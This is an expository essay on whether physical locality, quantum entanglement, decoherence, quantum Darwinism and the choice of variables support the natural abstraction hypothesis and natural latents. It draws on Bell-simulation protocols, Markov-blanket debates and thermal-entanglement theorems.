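Bell's theorem is less of a problem for natural latents, because their definition doesn't require the latent to exist in the past. If Alice and Bob measure along the same direction, b is always −a. The single bit that fixes both outcomes is an exact natural latent over them, because either outcome determines it and the outcomes are independent given it. Under its assumptions, Bell's theorem rules out the particles having carried such a bit for every possible direction all along. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to the recorded results, but it doesn't explain physically how they came to be correlated.

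Part of the Telephone Theorem also has a quantum counterpart. No quantum process acting on a message can increase the mutual information between the message and an untouched record of its source. But Wentworth's proof uses a joint distribution over the source and successive layers, and as Allen and colleagues point out, textbook quantum theory has no equivalent of a joint distribution over a system and its causal descendants. A full quantum version would therefore need a different proof and a quantum replacement for the deterministic constraints.

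Because entanglement can't be used to send signals, it does limited harm to agents' predictions. Alice's choice of measurement can't change Bob's statistics, so he can leave it out of his model without predicting his own results less accurately. Likewise, a mouse that ignores distant entangled particles predicts what it will see next just as well.

### The price of one bit

Another measure of the failure is how much Alice would have to tell Bob to imitate entanglement with classical equipment. She could send her exact measurement direction, but that would take infinitely many digits. *Approximate simulation of entanglement with a linear cost of communication* (2011) recounts that Gilles Brassard and colleagues found a method that always uses eight bits, and that others found methods that use 2.97 and then 2.19 bits on average. Toner and Bacon, in *The Communication Cost of Simulating Bell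 Correlations*, proved that one bit is enough to imitate spin measurements along any directions on a singlet pair.

In their protocol, Alice and Bob share two random directions, λ₁ and λ₂, in advance, each equally likely to point anywhere. Alice wants to measure along direction u and Bob along direction v. The function sgn is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones.

1. Alice answers a = −sgn(u·λ₁).
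2. She sends Bob the bit c = sgn(u·λ₁) sgn(u·λ₂), which is +1 if λ₁ and λ₂ are on the same side of the plane at right angles to u.
3. Bob answers b = sgn(v·(λ₁ + cλ₂)).

When u and v are the same, Alice and Bob always give opposite answers. Bob uses the bit to reverse λ₂ if u·λ₁ and u·λ₂ have opposite signs, so both terms in his sum have the sign of u·λ₁, and Alice answers with the opposite sign.

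For other directions, Toner and Bacon use symmetry to show that the average of ab equals the average of

2 sgn(u·λ₁) sgn(v·(λ₂ − λ₁)).

A random point on a sphere is equally likely to be at any height between the bottom and the top. Averaging over λ₂ therefore turns the second sign into −v·λ₁, and averaging over λ₁ then gives −u·v. This is −cos θ, exactly the quantum prediction. If Alice and Bob run many rounds together, they can compress the messages to about 0.85 bits per round.

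So shared randomness nearly suffices for a single pair, since only one bit of communication has to be added. But the shared cause itself is large. Its two directions are real-valued vectors with infinitely many digits, so the protocol is hardly a low-dimensional summary. It is also fine-tuned, as Wood and Spekkens note, because Alice's setting stays hidden from Bob only when the shared directions have the right distribution. And in a real Bell experiment, the bit would have to travel faster than light.

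The communication needed also rises with the size of the entangled system. *Lower bound on the communication cost of simulating bipartite quantum correlations* (2009) proves that one bit is not enough for two maximally entangled four-level systems, which are equivalent to two entangled pairs of spins if each side can measure its two spins jointly. Researchers are still working on the average amount needed when both sides can send messages, as in *Bounding Two-Way Average Communication Cost of Simulating Quantum Correlations* (2026).

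Toner and Bacon describe a case that needs many more bits. It uses *teleportation*, a method of transferring an unknown quantum state with entangled pairs and two ordinary bits per particle. If Alice teleports n two-level particles and Bob measures them all jointly, an exact classical imitation needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ in the worst case. For 50 particles, 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵, whereas teleportation uses 100 ordinary bits. Toner and Bacon left open whether an imitation that tolerates small errors would need as many bits.

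## Does entanglement reach the scale at which agents observe?

Almost any interaction between two quantum systems entangles them, so entanglement is extremely common. Yet people and animals never seem to notice it, and the Delft and Zurich groups needed elaborate equipment to demonstrate its effects. The main reason is *decoherence*, in which an object's surroundings constantly record its position, and these records hide its quantum behaviour from anyone who can examine only part of the world.

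### How air and light record a position

A quantum particle can be in a *superposition* of two positions, x and x′. It can then produce interference, such as the stripes that electrons form after passing through two slits. A particle that is simply in one place or the other can't do this. Suppose a dust grain is in such a superposition when an air molecule in the state χ bounces off it. The direction in which the molecule leaves depends on where the grain is, so (leaving out a constant factor)

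(|x⟩ + |x′⟩)|χ⟩ → |x⟩|χₓ⟩ + |x′⟩|χₓ′⟩.

The grain and the molecule are now entangled. The collision also multiplies the strength of the grain's interference by the overlap between χₓ and χₓ′, which is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 if a measurement could always tell them apart. Each further molecule multiplies it by another overlap. If each overlap is 0.999, ten thousand molecules reduce the interference by a factor of about 22,000.

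When x and x′ are closer together than the wavelength of the incoming particles, the interference after a time t is proportional to

e^(−Λt(x−x′)²),

where Λ is the *localisation rate*. *Conceptual issues in quantum cosmology* reproduces rates that the physicists Joos and Zeh published in 1985. *Apparent wave function collapse caused by scattering* gets similar rates from a separate calculation, with effective wavelengths of about 0.01 nanometres for air molecules and 2 millimetres for the cosmic background radiation. At separations larger than the wavelength, one collision is usually enough to distinguish the positions, so moving them farther apart makes little difference.

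The table combines these rates with a figure for a laboratory vacuum from *Investigating Notions of Entropy and Its Production in High Energy Particle Collisions* (2025). The times are rough estimates of how long interference lasts between two positions as far apart as the object is wide. For example, for a 10-micrometre (10⁻³ cm) grain in background radiation, Λ(x−x′)² is 10⁶ × (10⁻³)², or one per second.

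| Surroundings | Λ for a 10 μm grain (cm⁻² s⁻¹) | Time | Λ for a 10 nm molecule (cm⁻² s⁻¹) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 10³⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ s | 10³⁰ | 10⁻¹² s |
| Vacuum with 1,000 particles per cm³ | 10²³ | 10⁻⁵ s | 10¹⁷ | 10 s |
| Cosmic background radiation only | 10⁶ | 1 s | 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10¹⁶ years |

*Elements of Environmental Decoherence* points out that this effect affects a dust grain even in intergalactic space. A large molecule there could stay in superposition far longer than the age of the universe, but in air it would lose its interference almost at once.

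*Spacetime Quantum Mechanics and the Quantum Mechanics of Spacetime* describes the centre-of-mass positions of massive bodies as "habitually decohering" variables. These positions are also among the best examples of natural abstractions, probably for the same reason. Light and air molecules that scatter off a body carry information about its position to distant observers, and the scattering also destroys interference between the body's possible positions.

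### Where the entanglement goes

Decoherence doesn't remove entanglement. It spreads it over more and more particles. Suppose a two-level system starts in an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩, and each of n particles around it copies its value. The joint state becomes

(|000…0⟩ + |111…1⟩)/√2.

An observer who measures the system and some of the particles, but leaves out at least one, gets exactly the same statistics as if a fair coin had been tossed and the result copied to each of them. Only a measurement that involves every particle can reveal the superposition. For example, the system and each particle can be measured in a way that gives +1 for |0⟩ + |1⟩ and −1 for |0⟩ − |1⟩. The product of all n + 1 results is always +1, but if one particle is left out, the product of the rest is +1 or −1 at random. To reveal the superposition of a dust grain in air, an observer would have to catch and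 measure every molecule that had hit it.

Mutual information shows the same pattern. The system shares one bit with any single particle or any larger group short of all n, and two bits with all n together. The second bit is the quantum part, and it is available only to an observer with access to all n particles.

### Uncertainty in a deterministic universe

In the AXRP interview, Filan asked where probabilities come from if the many-worlds interpretation is right. Under that interpretation, the quantum state of the universe changes deterministically, and two different states never turn into the same one. Wentworth answered that the uncertainty comes from observation. Many different arrangements of billiard balls look the same to a person with a ruler, and chaos soon amplifies the differences that are too small for the ruler to measure.

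Filan objected that the person is part of the same universe, and that in a chaotic world everything seems to measure everything else extremely well. Wentworth replied that each thing measures only very particular features. The first ten bits of a chaotic system's state may come to depend on a hundred bits of its initial state, but ten bits can't contain all the information in a hundred. Similarly, a person's atoms can't encode the state of every other atom unless the rest of the universe has a very simple structure. Filan wondered whether the universe's low-entropy beginning would make its initial state easy to encode, but they didn't resolve the question.

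Entanglement suggests an answer to Filan's last question that neither of them gave. In classical physics, anyone who knows the exact state of the whole also knows the state of every part. In the example above, the state of the whole is very simple and known exactly, yet each particle has one bit of entropy. So a world that starts simple and follows deterministic laws can still have uncertainty in every small part, and chaos can then amplify it. On the many-worlds view, an observer who hasn't looked yet doesn't know which branch they are in. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about why the probabilities of branches should follow the usual quantum rule.

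### What a fragment can reveal

The physicist Wojciech Zurek and his colleagues treat the environment as a carrier of information as well as a source of decoherence. They call this approach *quantum Darwinism*, because some information about a system spreads in many copies while the rest becomes inaccessible. *On the relation between quantum Darwinism and approximate quantum Markovianity* (2022) defines *redundancy* as the number of fragments in the environment divided by the number an observer needs to learn nearly all the classical information about the system. If ten fragments out of a thousand are enough, the redundancy is 100, and a hundred observers can each learn the same information from different fragments.

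How much of this depends on the details of the interaction? Brandão, Piani and Horodecki (2013), in *Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism*, prove that part of it doesn't depend on them at all. They consider a system with d levels that starts out uncorrelated with n fragments and then interacts with them in any way whatever. For all but a share δ of the fragments, the result is almost the same as if someone had measured the system and then prepared the fragment according to the outcome. The measurement is the same for all of these fragments, so they can carry only classical information about the system, and only about that one measurement. The error is at most

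(27 d⁶ ln d / nδ³)^(1/3).

With a two-level system, 10¹⁵ fragments and δ = 1%, this is about 0.01. The theorem doesn't assume that interactions are local, so it holds even if every fragment acts directly on every other.

However, the bound is useless for large systems. For a system of 50 two-level particles, d⁶ is about 10⁹⁰, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms to serve as fragments. Brandão and colleagues show that some dependence on size is unavoidable. In their example, each of a system's n parts travels to a different fragment, so each fragment holds an intact quantum particle. The theorem is therefore useful for something as large as a cat only if it is applied to one small piece or feature at a time.

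The theorem also leaves open whether the fragments contain any information about the system. If the interaction scrambles everything at random, any fragment smaller than half the environment contains almost none. Brandão and colleagues conclude that observers agree on outcomes only because of the particular interactions found in nature. They prove that if each of t observers can identify the outcome with an error of at most ε, there are measurements on which all of them agree with probability at least 1 − 6tε^(1/4). This guarantee is rather weak, since even for ten observers who each make at most one error in a trillion, the guaranteed probability of agreement is only 94%.

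### Quantum Markov blankets

In the earlier example with 10¹⁵ fragments, Brandão and colleagues' theorem allows about 10¹³ exceptions, and that number grows with the environment. Qi and Ranard (2020), in *Emergent classicality in general multipartite states and channels*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the environment. All the exceptions lie in a region Q, which they call a quantum Markov blanket. For the same two-level system and error, Q needs at most about 890,000 fragments.

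The main idea of the proof is to collect information about the system as greedily as possible.

1. Choose the fragment, and the measurement on it, that reveal the most about the system. Then choose the fragment and measurement that add the most to what the first one revealed, and so on.
2. The measurements together can't reveal more than the system's entropy. If this is one bit, then among the first thousand choices at least one adds no more than a thousandth of a bit.
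3. That choice was the best available, so no other fragment could have added more. The fragments chosen before it form the blanket Q.

Given the measurement results from Q, every remaining fragment is therefore almost independent of the system.

This resembles Wentworth's blankets, but the screening off is weaker. The guarantee covers only one small piece of the environment at a time, and Q has to grow in proportion to the size of that piece. For example, after a random scrambling, no small fragment reveals anything, so Q can be empty, yet someone who controlled most of the environment could recover the system's whole quantum state. A pair of eyes takes in only a tiny share of the environment, so the weaker guarantee may be enough for natural abstraction.

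Q also doesn't have to surround the system in space. Qi and Ranard simulated a two-level system attached to the end of a row of seven spins with chaotic local interactions. In every case, the best blanket was the stretch of the row nearest the system, and it had to be longer at later times. The theorem doesn't require local interactions, but in this example they are why the blanket was a region next to the system.

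### Which variables to record

Both theorems take the division into fragments as given. Qi and Ranard note that a different division might single out a different measurement. Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly objected that natural abstraction's definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables.

The physicist who recommended closed equations of motion in a comment on their review also suggested an answer to this. In his research, he looks for variables with redundant records in many separate regions of space, and uses them to define the branches of the quantum state. He proposes using space to choose the variables. Any change of description within one patch of space should leave the branches unchanged, but a change that mixes patches may alter them.

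Mutual information already works this way, since relabelling the variables inside two patches doesn't change how much information the patches share. Describing two particles in separate patches by their centre of mass and their distance apart does change it, because each new variable depends on both patches. The proposal would therefore remove much of the ambiguity that worried the reviewers, but it makes natural abstraction depend on spatial locality again, this time for the choice of variables. Gravity may also make an exact division into patches impossible, though the inexactness is probably too small to affect the records that animals and machines use.

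Redundant records also fit Wentworth and Lorell's definition well. In the example with n copies, the recorded bit is an exact natural latent over the particles of the environment, because any one particle determines the bit and the particles are independent given the bit. Wentworth has described abstraction in several ways, and another commenter in the same discussion thought the one based on redundant information came closest to quantum Darwinism.

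Other researchers have tested quantum Darwinism in the laboratory. *Consensus About Classical Reality in a Quantum Universe* (2025) cites two earlier experiments with photons. *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (2025) reports the predicted branching structure, in which each alternative state of the system has its own set of records. It also reports that the *quantum discord*, the nonclassical part of the mutual information between the system and the fragments, vanished. In the example with n copies, discord is zero until an observer has all n particles. Experimenters choose the interactions in such circuits, so these results confirm that suitable interactions produce redundant records, but not that everyday surroundings do.

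Classical facts can appear even where entanglement is present. *Quantum Darwinism and the spreading of classical information in non-classical theories* (2020) proves, for a wide range of possible physical theories, that a theory with non-classical features can produce this kind of record only if it also allows entangled states and entangled measurements.

### Warm matter without entanglement

Heat can remove entanglement completely. Suppose two spins have their lowest energy in the singlet state, and the other three states all lie higher by an energy Δ. At a temperature T, the probability of the singlet is

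1/(1 + 3e^(−Δ/kT)).

The thermal state is entangled only if this exceeds ½, so all entanglement disappears once kT reaches Δ/ln 3, or about 0.91Δ. The spins are still correlated at that temperature. If Alice and Bob measure them along the same direction, the average product of their results is −⅓. This correlation fades gradually as the temperature rises further.

Bakshi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *High-Temperature Gibbs States are Unentangled and Efficiently Preparable* that the thermal state of a large system with local interactions has no entanglement above a temperature that doesn't depend on the number of particles. The thermal state is then a mixture of states in which each particle has its own separate state. Earlier results such as the thermal area law limited only the total of classical and quantum correlation.

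The theorem matters for screening off because a mixture of this kind has a classical hidden variable, the list of the particles' separate states. Given the list, the particles are independent, whatever anyone measures. But the list can be very long. In Bakshi and colleagues' construction for two-level particles, each particle is in one of six states, so the list can take up to 2.6 bits per particle.

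The temperature above which entanglement is guaranteed to vanish is also high. The guarantee applies when kT is more than 100DK times the strongest interaction, where K is the largest number of particles in one energy term and D is the largest number of other terms that any term overlaps. In a cubic grid where each pair of neighbors interacts, K is 2 and D is 10, so kT must be more than 2,000 times the interaction strength. At room temperature this covers only interactions weaker than about 10⁻⁵ electronvolts. A chemical bond has an energy of several electronvolts, and its electrons can stay entangled at any temperature an animal could survive. Bakshi and colleagues add that entanglement may persist at high temperatures when a strong external field acts on the particles or conservation laws restrict them.

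*When quantum thermal states look classical* (Putterman, Zlokapa and Cotler, 2026) extends the result to interactions that link each particle to all the others, provided that the total strength acting on each one stays limited. For pairs of particles on a D-dimensional grid, the interaction energy has to fall faster than 1/rᴰ with distance r. Gravity and unshielded electric forces don't meet this condition, because their energies fall as 1/r in three dimensions. Putterman and colleagues also find that local measurements can't detect the temperature at which entanglement appears, and that its appearance isn't a phase transition like freezing.

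### Averages over many pairs

Entanglement can also become undetectable when an instrument adds up the results from many particles. Suppose a source sends N singlet pairs at once. Alice measures her particles along a direction u and Bob measures his along v, but each sees only the sum of their own results. These sums are typically about √N in size. When N is large, the sums divided by √N are nearly Gaussian with variance 1, and their product averages −u·v, just as for a single pair.

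A shared cause can reproduce these statistics. The source can choose a random vector g whose three components are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Alice's result is u·g and Bob's is −v·g. Each result has variance 1, and the average of their product is −u·v for all directions u and v. This can't work for a single entangled pair, because each result must be exactly +1 or −1.

If Alice and Bob use only the signs of their sums as answers in the CHSH game, with the directions that work best for single pairs, S is 2.83 for one pair and about 2.47 for three. As the number of pairs N grows, S approaches 2, the most that a shared cause allows. Physicists call this disappearance of Bell violations in coarse measurements *macroscopic locality*. It applies only when the instruments can't resolve differences much smaller than √N, which excludes a detector that counts every particle.

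Most everyday instruments are far coarser than this. In a beam of 10¹² particles, √N is a millionth of the total, so a meter accurate to 1% would not detect the correlated fluctuations. Even if an instrument could detect them, the three numbers in g, known to limited precision, would be enough to explain them.

### When one pair controls a record

Bell experiments avoid this averaging by amplifying the result for each pair separately. Decoherence makes each stored outcome classical, and everyone who reads the file finds the same value. But the correlations between the files at the two ends still violate Bell's inequality, so on the usual assumptions no classical blanket in their past screens them off from each other.

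Agents who build such devices can therefore observe the exception directly. Someone who believed that all correlations had ordinary shared causes would underestimate how often players can win the CHSH game. Cooling the equipment makes it easier to isolate. According to *Apparent wave function collapse caused by scattering*, cooling to liquid-helium temperature can reduce the decoherence caused by gas and thermal radiation by nine orders of magnitude.

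A Bell experiment still has a small summary, because 15 numbers specify the quantum state of two two-level particles and give the probabilities for every possible measurement on them. But the parts of a quantum computer that carry out the computation have no effective classical description, as Qi and Ranard point out. An agent that knows the computer's program may have a short description of the quantum state of those parts, but predicting the results from it could still take an enormous amount of computation.

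## Are the everyday models that agents use local?

People and animals keep track of things like cats, neighbours and the price of bread, not the values of fields at points in space. Even if physics gives a sparse graph over field values, the graph over these everyday things may look quite different. The abstraction argument is about the things agents represent, so it requires this second graph to be sparse too, or at least to contain things that are far apart.

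### From field values to objects

Whether a coarse graph stays sparse depends on how one groups the small variables. Take a huge square grid where each spin acts on its four neighbours, and replace every 3 × 3 block with one variable. Twelve links cross the edge of a block, and they lead to only four other blocks. Now suppose someone forms each group from nine spins scattered at random over the grid. Those nine spins have 36 neighbours, nearly all in different groups. Repeating the random grouping raises the number of links to 324, while larger blocks made of neighbouring blocks still touch only four others. (The exact probabilities for blocks also include couplings between blocks that don't touch, but these are usually weak.)

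A stone or a cat is like a block because its atoms sit together, whereas a species, a company or a currency is more like a scattered group.

Leaving out detail can also mean that a model needs more of the past to predict what comes next. Suppose a traffic light changes once a minute, from green to amber to red and back to green. The next colour depends only on the present one. But someone who records only whether the light is green needs the last two entries to predict the next. If they are "green, not green", the light is now amber, so the next entry will be "not green". If both are "not green", the light is now red, so the next entry will be "green".

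Movement causes a bigger problem. Two billiard balls affect each other only when they touch, but any two balls on the table might touch at some point. A graph with one node for each ball's position therefore needs an edge between every pair, or 120 edges for 16 balls. A town of 10,000 people who might meet needs about 50 million. At any one moment, nearly all of these edges have no effect. The graph over field values avoids this problem because its nodes are fixed places.

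### Following a grasshopper

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, argues against the popular idea that a Markov blanket can mark where an agent ends and the rest of the world begins. The argument, which Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat, is about movement. If the nodes of the graph are small regions of space and time, a blanket is easy to draw around something that sits still or follows a predictable path. But a grasshopper, the example in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, may hop in either of two directions depending on what it senses. The model has to allow for both hops, so a blanket made of regions must either include some empty air or leave out some of the grasshopper. After ten unpredictable hops of a metre each, the grasshopper could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square metres.

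Waiting to see where the grasshopper goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a fact about the probabilities before anyone knows the values. For someone who knows every value, any set of nodes is trivially a blanket. To give the grasshopper its own node at each moment, wherever it is, a modeller must already have picked it out, and so doesn't need a blanket to find it.

Wentworth replied that this rules out only "structural" blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut the graph in two. A blanket can be any random variable that makes two parts of the world independent. For an animal, it might be the temperature and lighting at its skin, wherever the skin is. Demski later added a note to his post saying that the argument relied on an unnecessary assumption.

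Local physics supports Wentworth's reply, through a step that neither of them states. If physics is local, the probability of any complete history is a product of factors that each involve only neighbouring regions. For each path the grasshopper might take, we can draw a skin around the path thick enough that no factor involves both the inside and the outside. The probability is then a product of two parts, one involving only the inside and the skin, the other only the outside and the skin. So given the path and everything that happens at the skin, the inside and the outside are independent.

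This proof requires that the blanket include the grasshopper's starting state, if that was correlated with its surroundings, and that the regions along a path be enough to determine whether the grasshopper took it. The second condition holds for a grasshopper, because it looks like a grasshopper wherever it is, but not for a company's property, because whether a lorry belongs to the company depends on documents kept somewhere else.

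Demski pointed out a drawback of the more general blankets. If a blanket isn't made of nodes in a causal graph, it may not clearly separate what goes into an agent from what comes out, and some researchers want an agent's boundary to do that. One commenter suggested recovering this separation with a high-level causal model in which every intervention matches an intervention on the low-level one. Wentworth agreed that the simplest approach lacks something about where the agent is. In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, he wrote that he had no full answer for things that move, though he still thought blankets were the right building block.

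Organisms also keep replacing their boundaries. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues from this that stable Markov blankets are not a feature of organisms. But the temperature at an animal's skin is still a well-defined variable after the animal has replaced every skin cell, so the objection seems to apply mainly to blankets made of particular pieces of matter.

### Copies and calls

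Some things that never move are most closely linked to things far away. Two oaks of the same species in different countries have nearly the same DNA sequence, although neither has affected the other and most of the sequence doesn't show on the outside. Wentworth attributes this to information travelling through time, along a chain of ancestors that connects all the living trees.

Suppose the two oaks' last common ancestor lived 10,000 generations ago, their genome has 500 million letters, and each generation miscopies one letter in 100 million. The trees are then 20,000 copying steps apart but differ in only about 100,000 letters, or 0.02% of the genome. By contrast, in the noisy chain with a correlation of 0.9 per step, almost no correlation remained after 500 steps.

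Each act of copying is local, so the example is consistent with dynamical locality. It also fits Wentworth's idea that abstractions are information available far away. He notes that biologists had the concept of a species' DNA sequence well before they could read one in full. But with four possible letters at each position, the oaks share up to a billion bits, which a short name like "oak" refers to without summarising.

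A telephone call can link distant places within a second. Someone in London who rings a friend in Sydney, about 17,000 kilometres away, shares more information with the friend than with the people next door. The call is a long chain in a graph of field values, where neighbouring pieces of cable and equipment pass the signal on almost perfectly, but it is a single edge in a graph of people. The number dialled determines whom that edge connects to the caller.

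If any of 1,000 people might phone any other, the graph needs 499,500 edges, although at most 500 two-person calls can happen at once. If we add the telephone exchange as a node, the graph needs only 1,000 edges, because every call passes through the exchange. But the state of the exchange must then include every conversation, much as the electric field needed a value at every point.

Prices can work much better. In an idealised market where 1,000 traders affect each other only through the price of wheat, the traders are independent given the price, just as the spins in the Curie–Weiss magnet are independent given the shared field. The graph needs only 1,000 edges, which connect each trader to a single number, the price. It is sparse because of how the market works, and would be just as sparse if the traders lived on different continents.

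### Leaks and the choice of variables

Everyday models also leave out links that exist in the physical world. A programmer treats a computer's memory cells as separate, so that using one doesn't affect the others. But a memory chip stores each bit as electric charge, and repeatedly accessing one row of cells can disturb the charge in the next row enough to flip bits there. Engineers call this *rowhammer*, and attackers have used it to change data their programs had no permission to change. A commenter on one of Wentworth's early posts was unsure how to fit such effects into his account.

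The programmer's graph has no edge between two programs' data, but the physical graph connects them because the rows are next to each other. Physical locality therefore causes this leak, but engineers can also use it to work out where to look for similar leaks.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner criticise the way redundant information depends on the choice of variables. This would remain a problem even if a model had no missing edges. Adding copies of a variable, merging several into one, or switching from two particles' positions to their centre of mass and separation can change how much information is redundant. For example, if the positions are jointly Gaussian with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, they share 1.2 bits, while the centre of mass and separation share none. Chan, Lang and Jenner accept that there may often be one intuitively right choice, but they call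 this extremely speculative and know of no good theory for finding it.

They also doubt that the mathematics picks out separate concepts. Many parts of a gear reveal both its rotation speed and its temperature, so they also reveal any mixture of the two, such as the speed plus three times the temperature. People use the speed and the temperature but not the mixtures. The existing definitions pick out all the redundant information without dividing it into separate concepts.

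They also don't account for how hard the information is to use. If someone scrambles a message with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, the result keeps all its mutual information with the message, but a reader can't use it.

The physicist who commented on the review proposed defining variables by patches of space, which would resolve much of this issue for fields. It would help less with a grasshopper's position, which depends on every patch where the grasshopper might be, and it would hardly help with a price.

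### What counts as far

A supporter of the abstraction argument can reply that distance doesn't have to be spatial. Wentworth's early definition lets the modeller decide which variables count as nearby, using space, time or the graph itself. In one of his examples, a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles, the details of the route through the Bay Area affect the Los Angeles part only through the choice of highway and the rough time of arrival. These two facts mediate between the parts of the trip, but they are not a surface in space. Scientists also look for mediators when they control the variables needed to make a local experiment repeatable.

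This reply answers the counterexamples, but perhaps too easily. If "far" means "separated by many mediators", the data processing inequality guarantees that information cannot increase along the way, so no fact about oaks or telephones could count against the claim. Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly point out that, in the Telephone Theorem, the choice of blankets defines what "far away" means and also affects which abstraction one gets.

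The claim still has some content, because it requires most steps to lose information and most things to be many steps apart. Physical locality helps explain why there are so many steps, though it doesn't make them noisy. We can compare a cubic grid, where every node has six neighbours, with a graph that also has six neighbours per node but keeps branching without ever looping back.

| | Cubic grid | Branching graph |
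|---|---|---|
| Nodes within ten steps | 1,561 | about 14.6 million |
| Steps across a graph of 8 billion nodes | about 2,000 between typical nodes | 14 from the centre to the edge |
| Correlation after that many steps, at 0.9 per step | below 10⁻⁹⁰ | 0.23 |

The two graphs are equally sparse, but most nodes are far apart only in the grid. Interaction between neighbours in three-dimensional space gives a graph like the grid. Friendships, flights and phone calls give a graph more like the branching one, so rumours and infections can cross the world in a few steps.

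Another advantage of measuring distance in metres is that it doesn't require knowing how the variables depend on each other. The claim that information fades with distance in metres could therefore turn out to be false. It often is false for oaks, telephone calls and starlight, though it remains a good rule for most details of most objects. Measuring distance in graph steps avoids these exceptions mainly because the resulting claim is weaker.

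The appeal to science is also weaker than it looks. Scientists tend to keep the experiments they manage to repeat, so their success doesn't establish how much of the world allows repeatable experiments. Locality helps here too, because any new influence on a sealed experiment has to come through the walls. Without locality, a scientist could never rule out an influence that reached the experiment without crossing the walls.

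### Maps and territories

The problem of choosing variables raises the question of whether a Markov blanket is part of the world or only part of someone's model. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, distinguishes two uses of the term. A *Pearl blanket*, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is an ordinary Markov blanket in a statistical model. A *Friston blanket*, named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is supposed to be a real boundary, such as the surface of a cell. Friston uses these boundaries in a theory that living things maintain themselves by minimising *free energy*, roughly a measure of how badly they predict what they sense. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that showing Friston blankets exist takes assumptions about the world beyond the mathematics of Pearl blankets.

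Bruineberg and colleagues examine Friston's simulation of a "primordial soup", in which particles with short-range forces move through a fluid. Friston made a graph of which particles affected each other electrochemically, chose the eight most densely connected as the inside, and worked out their Markov blanket. In the simulated space, the blanket particles surrounded the eight much like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the particles were crowded together and mostly affected their neighbours. They also object that Friston left the Newtonian forces between the particles out of the graph without giving a reason.

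In a graph with larger variables, the blanket can be in an odd place. Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. Nerve cells in the spine make the leg kick when a doctor taps the knee with a hammer, but a command from the brain can also activate them. If we treat the brain's command as the inside, its blanket includes both the spinal signal and the hammer, even though the hammer isn't part of the patient. The hammer is included because someone who knows that the spinal cells fired and that the hammer didn't strike can infer a command from the brain, just as the referee's note made two coin tosses dependent.

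*Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) traces the intuition behind Markov blankets to networks without loops or time. An animal and its surroundings constantly act on each other, so a blanket between them generally has to include the history of the animal's surface, just as the blanket around Wentworth's box includes the history of its walls.

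The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about the world, but its theorems are about blankets and latents in a given model. Applying them to the world requires assuming that some choice of variables is right, or that all reasonable choices lead to similar summaries. Physical locality is probably the best support for this assumption, since it favours variables that describe patches of space. It is also probably why the blanket in Friston's simulation looked like a membrane.

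### One description or many

Wentworth thinks the summary of a gas is a property of the gas, not of anyone's mind. He wrote in 2025 that the usual few numbers contain everything that could help predict the gas's motion after a relatively short time, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

A writer trained in physics and philosophy disputed this in a 2026 essay. The writer accepts the mathematics of natural latents but doubts that the world must contain the latents the hypothesis needs. In the writer's view, physics is a patchwork of theories that each work at their own scale, and the summaries an observer finds useful depend on the scale at which the observer interacts with the world.

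One of the essay's arguments is that the entropy of a gas has no unique value. To count the gas's states, physicists divide a continuous range of positions and momenta into small cells, and they can choose the size of the cells. This seems a weak objection to Wentworth's example, because smaller cells add the same constant to the entropy of every state of a given gas, and experiments measure only differences in entropy. The choice of cells also doesn't affect which quantities the gas conserves.

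The essay makes a similar point about renormalization, in which physicists have to choose how to group spins into blocks. The choice matters, but it isn't arbitrary, because the interactions favour some groupings over others. Grouping neighbouring spins keeps the graph sparse, while grouping spins at random doesn't.

The argument about the limits between theories is harder to answer. The wave theory of light does not always turn smoothly into the theory of light rays as the wavelength shrinks. At a *caustic*, such as a bright line on the bottom of a swimming pool, the ray theory predicts infinite brightness. The real brightness is finite, with fine fringes, and physicists use ideas from both theories to describe it. The writer concludes that data from more and more scales might never fit into a single consistent description.

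A patchwork might still be enough for much of the hypothesis. In the first few microseconds after someone knocks a cup of hot coffee, pressure waves matter. Over a minute, the temperature matters more. By the next day the coffee is at room temperature, whatever its temperature was at the start. The best summary therefore depends on the time scale, but not on who wants the prediction. An alien predicting whether the coffee would still be hot in a minute would need its temperature too. Wentworth's claim about the gas also refers to a time scale. Over a long enough time even the energy changes, because real walls let heat through.

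It is less clear that different minds would care about the same scales. For a bacterium, water is thick and gravity hardly matters, so a mind of that size might need concepts people have never needed. The essay attributes the similarities between current AI systems to their training on text and photographs that people made, with instruments suited to human senses. If so, their similarity is only weak evidence about the concepts a mind with very different senses would use.
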